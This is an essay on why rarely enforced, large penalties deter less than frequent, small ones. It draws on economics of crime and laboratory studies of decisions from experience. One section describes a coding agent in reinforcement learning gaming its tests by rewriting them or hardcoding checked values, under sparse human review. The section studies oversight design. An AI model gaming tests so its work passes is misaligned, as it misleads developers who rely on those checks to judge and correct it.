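# Rare Penalties and Learning from Experience: Why Seldom-Enforced Punishments Are Underweighted

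## The question: when is a rare, large penalty worth as much as a frequent, small one?

Deterrence is the use of threatened punishment to discourage a forbidden act. Criminologists describe the threat by its certainty, the probability that a violation leads to punishment, and its severity, the size of the punishment. An enforcer can usually trade one for the other by checking less often and punishing harder. Whether the threat stays as strong depends on how people weigh an unlikely, large loss. People who have learned the odds from their own experience tend to choose as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are, which psychologists call underweighting of rare events. The same trade comes up in training AI systems when a developer can check only a small share of what a system does.

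Take one violation that earns 1 more than compliance does. With some probability, the audit rate q, an audit catches the violation and the violator pays a penalty P. The violator keeps the gain either way. The product qP is the expected penalty, the average cost of a violation. Three enforcement schedules share an expected penalty of 3:

| Schedule | Audit rate (q) | Penalty (P) | Expected penalty (qP) | Average wait for a penalty, in violations | Standard deviation of the payoff |
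| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.02 | 150 | 3 | 50 | 21 |
| B | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Under each schedule, a violation brings a gain of 1 and an expected penalty of 3, so it loses 2 on average. The schedules differ only in how often the penalty occurs and how large it is, from a rare disaster under A to something close to a regular fee under C.

### Why the three schedules should be equivalent

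The economist Gary Becker came to this problem in the 1960s, when he was late for a student's oral exam at Columbia University and had to choose between a parking lot and an illegal space on the street. In *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled that he weighed the likelihood of a ticket, the size of the fine and the price of the lot, then parked on the street and did not get a ticket. As he walked to the exam, he thought that the city had probably done a similar calculation when it decided how often to inspect and how much to fine.

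Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) reprints the 1968 article in which he set out his model. The model assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by spending his time and money in other ways. Expected utility is the sum of the values he puts on the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the model, differences in benefits and costs are enough to explain why some people offend and others don't, so there is no need to assume that offenders have special motives.

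Suppose the person is risk neutral, so he values a gamble at its average, and he knows q and P. Schedules A, B and C are then the same to him. He complies under all three because a violation costs him 2 on average. If the gain were 4, he would violate under all three.

The enforcer prefers rare, large penalties because audits cost money. Schedule A catches 2 violations in every 100 and schedule C catches 50, so C needs roughly twenty-five times as much checking for the same deterrence. Becker defined society's loss from crime as the sum of the net harm from offences, the expense of catching and convicting offenders, and the burden of punishment. If offenders are risk neutral, cutting q and raising P in proportion reduces the expense of catching them without changing the harm from offences or the burden of punishment. The enforcer should therefore push the audit rate towards zero and raise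 the penalty enough to maintain deterrence.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set the maximum fine at the offender's entire wealth and showed that, when offenders are risk-neutral, the best policy is to charge that maximum and audit at a correspondingly low rate. Actual enforcement has often had the low audit rate without the high fine. In 1995 the United States tax authority audited 1.7 percent of individual returns, close to the rate in schedule A, but the usual civil penalty was 20 percent of the unpaid tax. By Polinsky and Shavell's arithmetic, a taxpayer who underpaid by a dollar could expect to lose about two cents. To reach an expected penalty of 3 dollars at that audit rate, the authority would have had to take about 176 dollars for each dollar evaded.

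### What risk preference does to the trade

Few people are exactly risk neutral about large sums. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble. The schedules have the same average, but outcomes vary much more under the rare, large penalty, so a risk-averse person prefers the frequent, small penalty and a risk-seeking person prefers the rare, large one.

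Write U for the person's utility of money and Y for his wealth once he has pocketed the gain. The expected utility of a violation is then qU(Y − P) + (1 − q)U(Y). Raising the audit rate by one percent lowers this by one percent of q[U(Y) − U(Y − P)]. Raising the penalty by one percent lowers it by about one percent of qP × U′(Y − P), where U′ is the utility of one more unit of money. Divide both by qP, and certainty deters more than severity exactly when

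[U(Y) − U(Y − P)] / P > U′(Y − P).

The left side is the average utility per unit of the money the penalty takes away. The right side is the utility of one more unit to the person after he has paid the penalty. A risk-averse person values each unit more when he has less money, so the right side is larger and he responds more to severity. A risk seeker values each unit less when he has less money, so the inequality holds and he responds more to certainty.

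Suppose the person starts with a wealth of 200. If his utility is the square root of wealth, which is a mild form of risk aversion, a violation is as bad as a sure loss of 2.97 under schedule A, 2.11 under B and 2.01 under C. If his utility is the square of wealth, a mild taste for risk, the equivalent losses are 0.89, 1.80 and 1.98, so he still complies under all three. He would violate under A while complying under B and C only if his utility rose slightly more steeply than the fourth power of wealth, which would be an unusually strong taste for risk.

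So one schedule can hurt people more than another without changing what they do. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, derived two predictions from this. When the expected penalty exceeds the gain, as it does in schedules A to C, risk-neutral and risk-averse people comply whatever the mix of audits and fines, and only risk seekers can switch from violating to complying as audits become more frequent and fines smaller. When the gain exceeds the expected penalty, risk-neutral people and risk seekers always violate. Only risk-averse people might comply, and the same shift can make some of them stop.

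Judges and lawyers commonly held that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported this view. Becker inferred that offenders are risk seekers, at least over the range of punishments they face, because an expected-utility model allows no other explanation. The inference is valid given the model, but nobody had measured offenders' taste for risk, and anything else that makes people respond more to the chance of conviction would produce the same behaviour.

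People may not feel about years in prison as they do about money. Polinsky and Shavell pointed out that the stigma of having been in jail may come mostly with the first months, and that people discount years far in the future. Either would make a ten-year sentence less than ten times as bad as a one-year sentence. Someone who sees sentences this way is risk seeking about prison terms, even if he is risk averse about money, so raising the chance of prison deters him more than lengthening the sentence by the same proportion.

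### Knowing the odds and sampling them

So far we have assumed that the offender knows q and P. Becker wrote that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge, which is fair as a general remark. But the three schedules are equivalent only if the offender is right about q, or is wrong by the same factor under each. A risk-neutral person who acts as if every audit rate were a third of its true value faces an apparent expected penalty of 1 under A, B and C. He is close to violating under all three schedules, and they deter him equally.

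The schedules no longer deter equally when people's error about the audit probability grows as audits become rarer. Suppose someone acts as if the probability of 0.02 under schedule A were 0.005, but gets the 0.5 under schedule C about right. His apparent expected penalty is 0.75 under A, which is less than the gain, and 3 under C, so he violates under A and complies under C even without a taste for risk.

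One possible explanation for this pattern of error is how the person learned about the penalty. In a decision from description, a person is told the outcomes and their probabilities before choosing. *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, an article on police work, gives a standard laboratory example, a choice between 3 dollars for sure and a 0.8 chance of 4 dollars, otherwise nothing. In a decision from experience, the person isn't told the odds, but chooses repeatedly and sees what happens each time.

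If a railway fines passengers without tickets on schedule A, a passenger who reads "2 in 100, fine 150" on a poster has a description of the penalty, while one who rides without paying has a sample. After twenty rides, there are about two chances in three that he has never met an inspector, in which case riding free has cost him nothing. Another passenger, caught on his second ride, has paid an average of 75 a ride. The average across all passengers is correct, but most individual records are too low and a few are far too high. This imbalance is much milder under schedule C.

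The two ways of learning also seem to lead people to opposite choices. In *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, Erev and Marx (2023) contrasted the sampling experiments, in which people underweight rare events, with a classic question posed in words. In answer to that question, 83 percent of participants said they would rather lose 5 for certain than take a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. An enforcer who generalised from the worded question would pick schedule A. Erev and Marx argued that this is a mistake wherever people learn about enforcement from experience.

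### A policy in training

In machine learning, the counterpart of the passenger without a ticket is a policy, the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it has observed so far. In a language model, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities.

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can open and edit files and run programs, has to repair a faulty function so that a set of tests passes. A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the task to handing in the result. A program scores each finished rollout, and the score is the reward. The agent can earn the reward by repairing the function or by gaming the tests, for instance by rewriting them or by making the function return only the exact values they check for. Gaming the tests is the violation.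 On hard tasks it works more often than honest repair, and the gain of 1 represents that advantage in average reward.

The tests cannot distinguish a gamed solution from a real one. A reviewer who reads the code can, but reading takes time, so the developer sends only a few rollouts for review. Under schedule A, the reviewer catches 2 gamed rollouts in 100, and the developer deducts 150 from the reward of each.

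Policy gradient is a family of training methods that make actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The current policy produces a batch of rollouts. Because it picks actions by chance, attempts at the same task differ, and some are honest while others game the tests.
2. Each rollout receives its reward, less the penalty if a reviewer caught it.
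3. The training program subtracts a baseline, such as the batch's average reward. The remainder is the rollout's advantage.
4. The program changes the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

In symbols, each rollout contributes a change in the weights proportional to

advantage × ∇ log π(rollout),

where π(rollout) is the probability that the policy gave to the actions in that rollout, and ∇ log π(rollout) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. The program adds up the contributions, takes a small step, and starts again with a fresh batch from the changed policy.

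These four steps don't give the policy the values of q or P. A developer could write them into the agent's instructions, but that would be closer to the poster than to the ride. The weights change only in response to rewards the policy actually received. A batch may contain thirty gamed rollouts and no audit, in which case gaming is rewarded as success and becomes more likely. In another batch, the reviewer catches one gamed rollout, and its reward, about 150 lower than the others', pushes the policy strongly away from gaming. The description alone doesn't make it obvious whether many small pushes towards gaming and a rare large push against it balance as the expected penalty would suggest.

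### The two arguments

Mungan and Klick, in *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, trace the presumption that certainty deters more than severity back 250 years. According to the deterrence argument, certainty deters more because people underweight rare penalties. This explanation requires four things to be true. First, people who sample outcomes must underweight the rare ones. Second, would-be offenders must learn the audit rate mainly by sampling, from their own violations or those of people they know. Third, the underweighting must get proportionally worse as audits get rarer, since otherwise schedules A and C would still tie. Fourth, underweighting must explain why certainty deters more better than rival explanations do, including Becker's, that offenders are risk-seeking.

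The training argument applies the same conclusion to machines. On this argument, a policy in training also learns from experience. It sees a finite number of rollouts, and under sparse audits very few of them contain a penalty. The policy should therefore underweight the penalty as people do, and a developer who keeps the expected penalty fixed should prefer schedule C to schedule A. This adds an assumption to the human finding, that policy-gradient updates treat a rare, large loss the same way as a person choosing from a handful of remembered outcomes does. The two cases are similar before a penalty arrives, since a person who has never met an inspector and a batch of rollouts without an audit both provide no penalty to learn from. The argument depends on whether they are still similar once a penalty arrives, when the passenger may stop riding free altogether and the training program scales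 a weight update by a very large negative number.

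## How people treat rare outcomes they have learned by sampling

The deterrence argument and the training argument both start from the finding that people who learn odds by sampling underweight rare outcomes. Psychologists have tested this mostly with buttons on a computer screen. Each button gives points at fixed odds, which participants aren't told and can learn only by pressing the buttons.

### Two laboratory designs

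In the free-sampling design, people explore the options first and then choose once. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two options. Half of the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could press them as often as they liked, free of charge, to see the outcomes. When they felt ready, they picked one button for a single draw that paid real money.

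In the repeated-choice design, each choice affects the participant's earnings. Greg Barron and Ido Erev ran an influential version in 2003, in which participants chose between two buttons 400 times. After each press, the screen showed only the outcome of the button they had pressed.

Hertwig and colleagues took all six of their problems from Barron and Erev's experiment. The table shows how often people took the gamble in the four problems that had a sure alternative. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports the repeated-choice figures, which are shares of all presses.

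| Gamble | Sure alternative | Rare outcome | Told the odds | Free sampling | Repeated choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% | 60% |
| 0.8 chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.8 chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% | 63% |
| 0.1 chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% | 27% |

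The first row can be read as an enforcement problem. Complying costs 3, and violating costs nothing unless there is an audit, which has a probability of 0.1 and carries a penalty of 32. The gain from violating is therefore 3, and the expected penalty is 3.2. Twice as many students "violated" after sampling as after reading the odds. But in schedules A to C the expected penalty is three times the gain, and people who switch to violating when the two are nearly equal might not do so there.

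In every row, samplers favoured the option that does better on most draws, as people would if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. A taste for risk can't explain this, because samplers mostly took the gamble in the first row and mostly refused it in the second, though both rows involve losses. The two rows about gains show the same reversal. Hertwig and colleagues also set two problems in which both options were gambles. In one, 12 percent of samplers preferred a 0.025 chance of 32 to a 0.25 chance of 3, compared with 64 percent of those who had read the odds. In the other, a 0.2 chance of 4 against a 0.25 chance of 3, the difference went the same way but wasn't statistically significant.

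### How large the gap is

Psychologists call the difference between the two groups the description–experience gap. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) collected 80 sets of free-sampling data, in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices from experience. On average, samplers were 9.7 percentage points more likely than readers to choose the option that someone who underweights rare outcomes would choose. Of the 33 data sets that allowed the comparison, 21 showed a gap in the expected direction.

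That average combines two kinds of problem. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, but it almost vanished when both options were gambles. Most of the choices between two gambles came from two studies, so the contrast is less secure than one would expect from the total number of choices. Still, the 20-point gap is more relevant to enforcement if compliance has a known cost and only violation is a gamble.

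The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Wulff and colleagues found that the theory, with its standard settings, correctly predicted samplers' choices 13.4 percentage points less often than the other group's. On this measure, a smaller gap remained when people chose between two gambles. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference on either measure, but the gap shrank as participants worked through more problems.

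When a sure option was available, the gap between readers' and samplers' choices widened as the rare outcome became rarer. This gives some support to the deterrence argument, which depends on underweighting getting proportionally worse as audits get rarer. But a gap in choices doesn't measure how far people's weighting departs from the true probability. It may also combine two errors, with readers giving the rare outcome too much weight and samplers giving it too little, so a 20-point gap could come mainly from the readers.

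### Sampling error

The simplest explanation is that many samplers never saw the rare outcome. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48 percent chance of missing an outcome whose probability is 0.1. In the problem with a 0.1 chance of winning 32, the median student pressed that button seven times, and 18 of 25 students never saw the 32.

Small samples also mislead people who do see the rare outcome. Hertwig and colleagues gave the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a button with a 0.1 chance of some event. About 285 of them see it exactly twice, as they should. Another 323 see it more often and 392 less often. The railway passengers' records were lopsided in the same way. Wulff and colleagues expressed this imbalance as the skewness of the number of times the event turns up:

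skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(Np(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the event and N the number of draws. Skewness is zero when p is one half, positive when p is smaller, and larger for rarer events and shorter samples. With seven draws it is about 1 for an event with a probability of 0.1. A hundred draws reduce it to 0.27.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error could account for the whole finding. As Barron and Ursino describe their view, the students in Haifa weighed the outcomes they saw in the ordinary way, but their samples were unrepresentative. A standard model of choice reproduced the students' decisions once Fox and Hadar replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had observed.

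The Haifa data give this view a good deal of support. Of the 25 students who sampled a gamble with a 0.1 chance of losing 32, 12 saw the loss in fewer than 10 percent of their draws, and all 12 took the gamble. Six of the other 13 took it. That 46 percent is close to the 36 percent among students who had read the odds, though 13 people are too few to show whether the difference is real. Wulff and colleagues concluded that sampling error was the largest single cause of the gap. People who could choose when to stop sampling drew a median of 14 times before deciding between a gamble and a sure thing.

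Researchers can remove sampling error by matching the description to the sample. If one participant sees a loss in one draw out of ten, another reads that the probability of a loss is 10 percent. In *Sample decisions with description and experience*, Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) added a third group, who read the record of someone else's draws. This group had the same evidence as the samplers but hadn't done the sampling, which matters because even an accurate sample is weaker evidence than a stated probability.

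Their method applies to the choice between a 0.1 chance of losing 32 and a sure loss of 3. The gamble is better on average if the chance of the loss is below 3/32, or about 0.094. Someone who reads that the chance is 0.1 therefore knows that the gamble is worse. But if he has only seen one loss in ten draws, and began by thinking every probability equally likely, he should still give a 28 percent chance to the gamble being better. That is some reason to take it, but not enough, because his average estimate of the chance of a loss is one in six, which is above 3/32.

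In two experiments with a total of 513 participants, Klingebiel and Zhu found that this difference in evidence accounted for a third of the gap. The other two thirds was a difference between people who drew the samples and people who only read the record, and it was not statistically significant on its own. They excluded cases in which a sampler saw only one outcome or drew fewer than five times, so the estimate applies to people who had seen the rare outcome at least once.

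Barron and Ursino took a more direct approach by letting the people who learned by sampling see every outcome. They first had 121 students in the Boston area each make 13 choices between described gambles, to find a pair that the student valued equally. One gamble in the pair offered a small chance of a large prize, such as a 0.1 chance of 40 dollars, and the other offered a large chance of a smaller prize. Some students then chose between the two from a description. The others drew every ball, one at a time, from two boxes of 100 balls each. They could keep a tally on paper, and most did. The experimenters then refilled the boxes with the same balls, and each student chose one box for a single paid draw.

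There was still a gap. Only 38 percent of the students who had emptied the boxes chose the long shot, compared with 56 percent of those who had read the odds. Sampling error can't be the cause, since the students who emptied the boxes had seen the exact proportions. It is less clear whether they underweighted the prize in absolute terms, because Barron and Ursino used descriptions to find the point of indifference. If students give a described long shot too much weight, someone who weighs it correctly after sampling will turn it down, just as someone who underweights it would.

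Other studies that made people sample everything had mixed results. Klingebiel and Zhu list three studies with no significant gap, one in which the gap reversed, and one in which it persisted. Across the larger body of data, Wulff and colleagues found that a gap remained when sampling error was close to zero. Something other than sampling error therefore seems to contribute to the gap, but in free sampling its effect is small enough to go undetected in a single study.

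### Small samples from memory, and recent outcomes

In repeated choice, people underweight rare outcomes even when they see many outcomes. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, had 24 Technion students choose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 0.15 chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. Every student faced the same prepared sequence, in which the risky option lost 20 points exactly 15 times. The screen showed the results of both options after each choice, so no one could miss the losses by luck or by avoiding the risky option. The students still chose the risky option 74 percent of the time overall and 80 percent in the second half. Barron and Ursino present the same experiment, with the same figures, as evidence that underweighting doesn't require sampling error.

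One explanation is that people rely on small samples of their experience. A person may have seen hundreds of outcomes, but he recalls only a few when choosing and picks the option with the better average among those. A few memories, like a few draws, usually don't include a rare outcome.

Under this rule, a person who recalls five random outcomes of the gamble with a 0.1 chance of losing 32 will recall no loss 59 percent of the time, and will then take the gamble. For the four rows of the table above, the rule predicts that people will choose the gamble 59, 26, 74 and 41 percent of the time. Barron and Erev's participants chose it 60, 40, 63 and 27 percent of the time. Using a sample of five for all four problems puts every prediction on the correct side of 50 percent, but three of the predictions miss by 11 to 14 percentage points.

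Under this rule, the rate of risky choices can fall and then rise as people recall more outcomes. In Barron and Yechiam's problem, a person who recalls two outcomes chooses the risky button 72 percent of the time, but one who recalls five chooses it only 44 percent of the time. The rate returns to 72 percent with seven outcomes, because a single loss of 20 then averages 2.9 per outcome, just under the sure loss of 3. Relying on small samples therefore doesn't guarantee that most people will gamble, and the rule can fit a wide range of choice rates if the number of recalled outcomes is free to vary.

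Recency is a similar explanation. If people give the latest outcomes more weight than earlier ones, a rare loss usually has little influence because it is seldom recent. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. The later half predicted 75 percent of the final choices and the earlier half 59 percent. But Wulff and colleagues found that recency depended on whether people could decide when to stop sampling. People who stop once the latest draws convince them will appear to overweight recent draws, even if they remember all draws equally well.

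Barron and Yechiam found that students making repeated choices picked the risky button 77 percent of the time after a round without a loss and 56 percent of the time after a round with one. Students reacted to a fresh loss, but they still took the risk more than half the time, so recency can't account for all of the underweighting.

People's reaction to a rare loss also changes direction over time. In 2015 Ori Plonsky, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ido Erev described this as a "wavy" response to rare events. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same pattern with Barron and Yechiam's payoffs and with similar ones. For about five rounds after a loss, participants took the risky option more readily than usual, as if another loss were not yet due. Over the next five they grew more cautious, although they had seen only good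 outcomes since the loss. Someone who simply gave more weight to recent outcomes would instead be most cautious straight after the loss and then relax.

The two experiments gave different results for the rounds just after a loss. Barron and Yechiam's fixed sequence may partly explain this, since five of its 15 losses fell between rounds 19 and 25, when students were still learning about the buttons and losses often came close together. In the second half of the experiment, where losses were far apart, the drop after a loss was only from 81 to 74 percent and no longer significant.

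### What makes people avoid a rare loss

A person who has just received a large penalty for choosing an option may never choose it again. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001. It arises because people who overrate a risky option keep choosing it and are corrected by further outcomes, whereas people who underrate it stop choosing it and see no further outcomes that could correct them.

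Barron and Ursino list the hot stove effect among the causes of underweighting, which is correct for rare gains. A person who draws a run of zeros from a button with a 0.1 chance of winning 32 may give up before winning. The effect is reversed for rare losses, because a person who meets the loss early gives up and so appears to overweight it.

The table's first problem shows roughly how strong the effect would be if it acted alone. Suppose a person tries the gamble, a 0.1 chance of losing 32, and stays with it as long as his average result is better than the sure loss of 3. If the first loss comes within ten presses, as it would for 65 percent of people, his average is −3.2 or worse and he quits for good. Even if everyone else kept gambling to the end, the gamble's share of 400 presses couldn't exceed 37 percent. Barron and Erev's participants chose it 60 percent of the time, and the screen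 showed nothing about the button they hadn't pressed. Many of them must have returned to the gamble after losing.

Research by Christopher Madan, Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch, which Klingebiel and Zhu mention, suggests that people who have seen a rare, extreme outcome may remember it as more frequent than it was. This would reduce the underweighting that small samples cause. If a loss with a probability of 0.1 makes up a fifth of what comes to mind, a person who recalls five outcomes takes the gamble 33 percent of the time instead of 59 percent. However, this bias cannot affect someone who has never experienced the loss.

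Which tendency is stronger should therefore depend on what the person has already experienced and what he can still observe. Before the first penalty, sampling error and small samples both make the risky option look safe, and the rarer the penalty, the longer this lasts. After it, the hot stove effect and the vividness of the loss lead him to avoid that option, and they should dominate when he has few occasions to try again. Over a long series of small stakes, people do try again, remember mostly good outcomes, and go back to underweighting the penalty.

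Feedback on the forgone option removes the hot stove effect, because a person who has switched to the safe option still sees what the risky one would have brought. Barron and Yechiam's students had this feedback and took the risk 74 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent in Barron and Erev's problem without it. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two problems also used different losses and probabilities, so feedback may not be the reason. Railway passengers often get this feedback, since someone who has bought a ticket can still see whether an inspector comes.

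### Expecting the loss and taking the risk

People seem to gamble even when they overestimate the chance of a loss, so believing that the loss is unlikely may not be why they do it. From round 51 onwards, Barron and Yechiam asked their students to estimate the chance that the risky button would produce the loss of 20 in the next round. The average estimate was 27 percent, although the loss had occurred in about 16 percent of the rounds so far. If the chance were 27 percent, the risky button would lose 5.4 points on average, compared with a sure loss of 3 from the other button. The students still chose the risky button four times in five.

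Averaging over different people doesn't explain the mismatch, because 15 of the 24 students gave estimates that clashed with their own choices. All 15 overestimated the chance of the loss while choosing as if they underweighted it. The result held in a longer experiment with 40 students, where it made no difference whether the payoffs were gains or losses. It also appeared when the rare outcome was a good one. When students chose between a 15 percent chance of winning 18 and a sure 2.7, they estimated the chance of winning at 21 percent but chose the gamble only 19 percent of the time.

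Barron and Yechiam concluded that judgement and choice draw on separate processes. Estimates of a rare event's probability tend to be too high because rare events stand out in memory and because errors in estimation tend to push low numbers upwards. People's choices, however, depend on a small sample of outcomes, which usually doesn't include the rare event. After a loss, students rated another loss as less likely but became more careful. The researchers found a similar split outside the laboratory, in a 2002 survey of Israeli students about suicide bombings. Students asked about their behaviour reported more caution on the day after a fatal attack than after a quiet day, while a separate group, asked about the risk, thought another attack less likely.

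Judgement and choice were still somewhat connected. In the longer experiment, students who gave higher estimates of the loss took the risk less often.

Szollosi and colleagues repeated the task with 412 participants over three experiments and got the same averages, but explained them differently. They argued that most people were trying to predict the next round, so their estimates of the chance of a loss changed from round to round. If a person puts that chance at 10 percent in four rounds and at 90 percent in the fifth, his average estimate is 26 percent. He sensibly presses the risky button in the first four rounds and the safe one in the fifth, so he takes the risk 80 percent of the time. Both figures almost exactly match Barron and Yechiam's. His choices follow from his beliefs in every round, but he is mistaken in seeing a pattern in a random sequence.

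The individual records fit this account. Szollosi and colleagues classified 77 percent of participants as pattern seekers because their estimates rose or fell with the number of rounds since the last loss. Eighty-three percent of participants were less likely to take the risk in rounds when their estimate of the loss was higher. At the end, participants recalled about 15 losses on average, when the true number was 18, so poor memory for the rare event doesn't explain much.

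The experimenters then paid some participants for accurate estimates as well as for good choices. These participants' estimates fell towards the true 15 percent, and in the largest experiment they took the risk significantly more often. If judgement and choice were separate, there would be no obvious reason for the extra payment to change their choices.

Underweighting still describes people's choices after this re-examination, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they underestimate how common the penalty is. A person may know the rate quite well and still take the risk because he thinks he knows when the penalty won't come. Pattern seeking may also involve relying on small samples, since a person who asks what usually happens three rounds after a loss has only a few matching rounds to consult, however many he has seen.

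### When people have both a description and experience

Outside the laboratory, people often know something about a penalty before they risk it, and in free sampling even a little knowledge can greatly reduce underweighting. Klingebiel and Zhu cite two studies in which the experimenters told participants which outcomes were possible but not how probable they were. The participants showed little underweighting, and some overweighted the rare outcome. Someone who knows that a large loss is possible doesn't take ten draws without one as proof that the button is safe. But this knowledge doesn't always remove the gap, since Klingebiel and Zhu still found one after telling their own participants the possible outcomes.

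Full information seems to help less once people choose repeatedly and see the results. Barron and Ursino mention several experiments in which participants knew the payoffs and probabilities from the start but still came to underweight the rare outcome after repeated choices with feedback. Plonsky, Ayoub and Roth (2025), in *Underweighting of rare events in strategic games*, extended this to games between two people. The first player could stay out and receive nothing, or go in. If the first player went in, the second player's move determined whether the first lost 5 for certain or faced a lottery with a 0.9 chance of winning 5 and a 0.1 chance of losing 100. The lottery loses 5.5 on average, so a risk-neutral or risk-averse first player should always stay out.

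The pairs played 60 rounds. A full description of the game stayed on the screen, and after each round the players saw what their other option would have paid. Plonsky and colleagues report that players departed strongly from the prediction and behaved as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. To rule out boredom and generosity, which would tempt the first player to go in under both versions, the researchers ran a second version with a rare gain in place of the rare loss. Social motives also played some part.

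People may therefore give a published audit rate its full weight when they first consider a violation, then less weight after each violation that goes unpunished. Other people can learn to rely on this. The second players in these games faced no rare loss themselves, and they often gave up points in a round to offer the first player the lottery, apparently because they had realised he would take it.

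## What small samples predict for fines, and what enforcement experiments found

If people rely on small samples of their experience, we can calculate how often a person would violate under schedules A, B and C. We can then compare these predictions with the results of experiments in which people could cheat or break a rule and were sometimes penalized for it.

### If people recall five past violations

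Suppose someone has violated a rule many times and knows how each violation turned out. Each one gained him b, and sometimes an audit led to a penalty P. Before the next choice, he recalls k of those violations at random, averages their payoffs, and violates again if the average exceeds 0, the payoff from complying. If m of the k violations were penalized, their total payoff was kb − mP.

When P is larger than kb, one remembered penalty makes this total negative. He therefore violates only if he recalls no penalty at all, which has a probability of

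(1 − q)^k.

P doesn't appear in this formula, so with a gain of 1 and five remembered violations, a penalty of 6 deters him exactly as much as a penalty of 6,000. All three schedules have penalties above 5, so only their audit rates matter. He violates 90 percent of the time under schedule A, 59 percent under B and 3 percent under C.

In *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement*, Roth, Plonsky and colleagues (2020) made the same kind of calculation and found a 0.096 chance that a random sample of five includes an event with a 2 percent probability. The violation rates in the table are calculated from the rule, not measured from anyone's behaviour.

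| Violations recalled (k) | Schedule A (q = 0.02, P = 150) | Schedule B (q = 0.1, P = 30) | Schedule C (q = 0.5, P = 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96% | 81% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% | 1% |
| 20 | 67% | 12% | 0.1% |

Schedule C's penalty is too small for the formula to apply to samples of ten and twenty. A person who recalls ten violations will tolerate one penalty among them, and a person who recalls twenty will tolerate three. This barely affects the result, because about half of the violations they recall will have brought a penalty.

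Schedule A deters least at every sample size. The deterrence argument holds only if underweighting gets proportionally worse as audits get rarer, which is what happens when a person follows this rule.

Severity does matter below the threshold. At an audit rate of 0.1, a person who recalls five violations violates 92 percent of the time if the penalty is 4, because one remembered penalty in five doesn't deter him. Raising the penalty to 6 cuts this to 59 percent, and raising it further has no effect. The rule can also make people too cautious, since he complies 41 percent of the time with a penalty of 6 even though it averages only 0.6 per violation, less than the gain.

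Assuming that everyone has the same sample size makes the threshold sharp. If some people average over thirty or forty outcomes, a penalty of 50 will deter a few whom a penalty of 20 would not, and raising the penalty loses its effect gradually.

Raising the certainty of punishment also has little effect when audits are very rare. Doubling the audit rate from 0.5 to 1 percent lowers the violation rate only from 97.5 to 95.1 percent, while doubling it from 10 to 20 percent lowers it from 59 to 33 percent. For small q the formula is close to 1 − kq, so with five remembered violations each extra percentage point of auditing removes about five percentage points of violations. To halve violations, the enforcer must audit about 13 percent of them, which is about twenty-six times a starting rate of 0.5 percent.

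### If recent outcomes count for more

Recency gives severity a little more influence. Suppose a person keeps a running estimate V of what a violation pays. After each occasion, he moves V towards the latest payoff by a fraction α of the difference, where α is called the step size. He also sees what a violation would have brought even when he complied, like a passenger who has bought a ticket and watches for the inspector.

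After a long run without penalties, V is close to b. A penalty then lowers it to b − αP. If αP is larger than b, the estimate is negative and he starts to comply. Each later occasion without a penalty shrinks the damage by a factor of 1 − α, so after n of them

V = b − αP(1 − α)^n.

He goes back to violating once V is positive again, which takes about

n = ln(αP/b) / α

occasions when α is small. This too is arithmetic from an assumed rule. The penalty now matters, but only through its logarithm.

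With a step size of 0.1, the formula gives 27 occasions of compliance after a penalty of 150 and 11 after a penalty of 30. An exact count gives 26 and 11. Doubling a penalty adds about seven occasions, whatever its original size. Under schedule A, raising the penalty tenfold to 1,500 would less than double the length of each spell of compliance, from 27 occasions to 50. Doubling the audit rate would produce twice as many spells, although some would overlap.

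Raising the penalty sometimes does more than raising its certainty. A penalty one percent larger lengthens each spell by 1/ln(αP/b) percent, which is 0.37 percent under schedule A and 0.91 percent under B. One percent more auditing produces one percent more spells. More auditing therefore does more only when αP is more than about 2.7 times the gain, which means a penalty above 27 at this step size. For penalties between 10 and 27, raising the penalty does more, as long as spells seldom overlap.

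Under Schedule C, a single penalty of 6 lowers the estimate only from 1 to 0.4, but penalties arrive on half of all occasions, so the estimate stays around −2 and he almost never violates. Under A he violates only if the last 26 occasions brought no penalty, which happens 59 percent of the time, and under B only if the last 11 brought none, which happens 31 percent of the time. The true rates are somewhat lower, because two penalties close together deter him for longer than one. The schedules rank the same as before, but the size of the gap between A and B is different.

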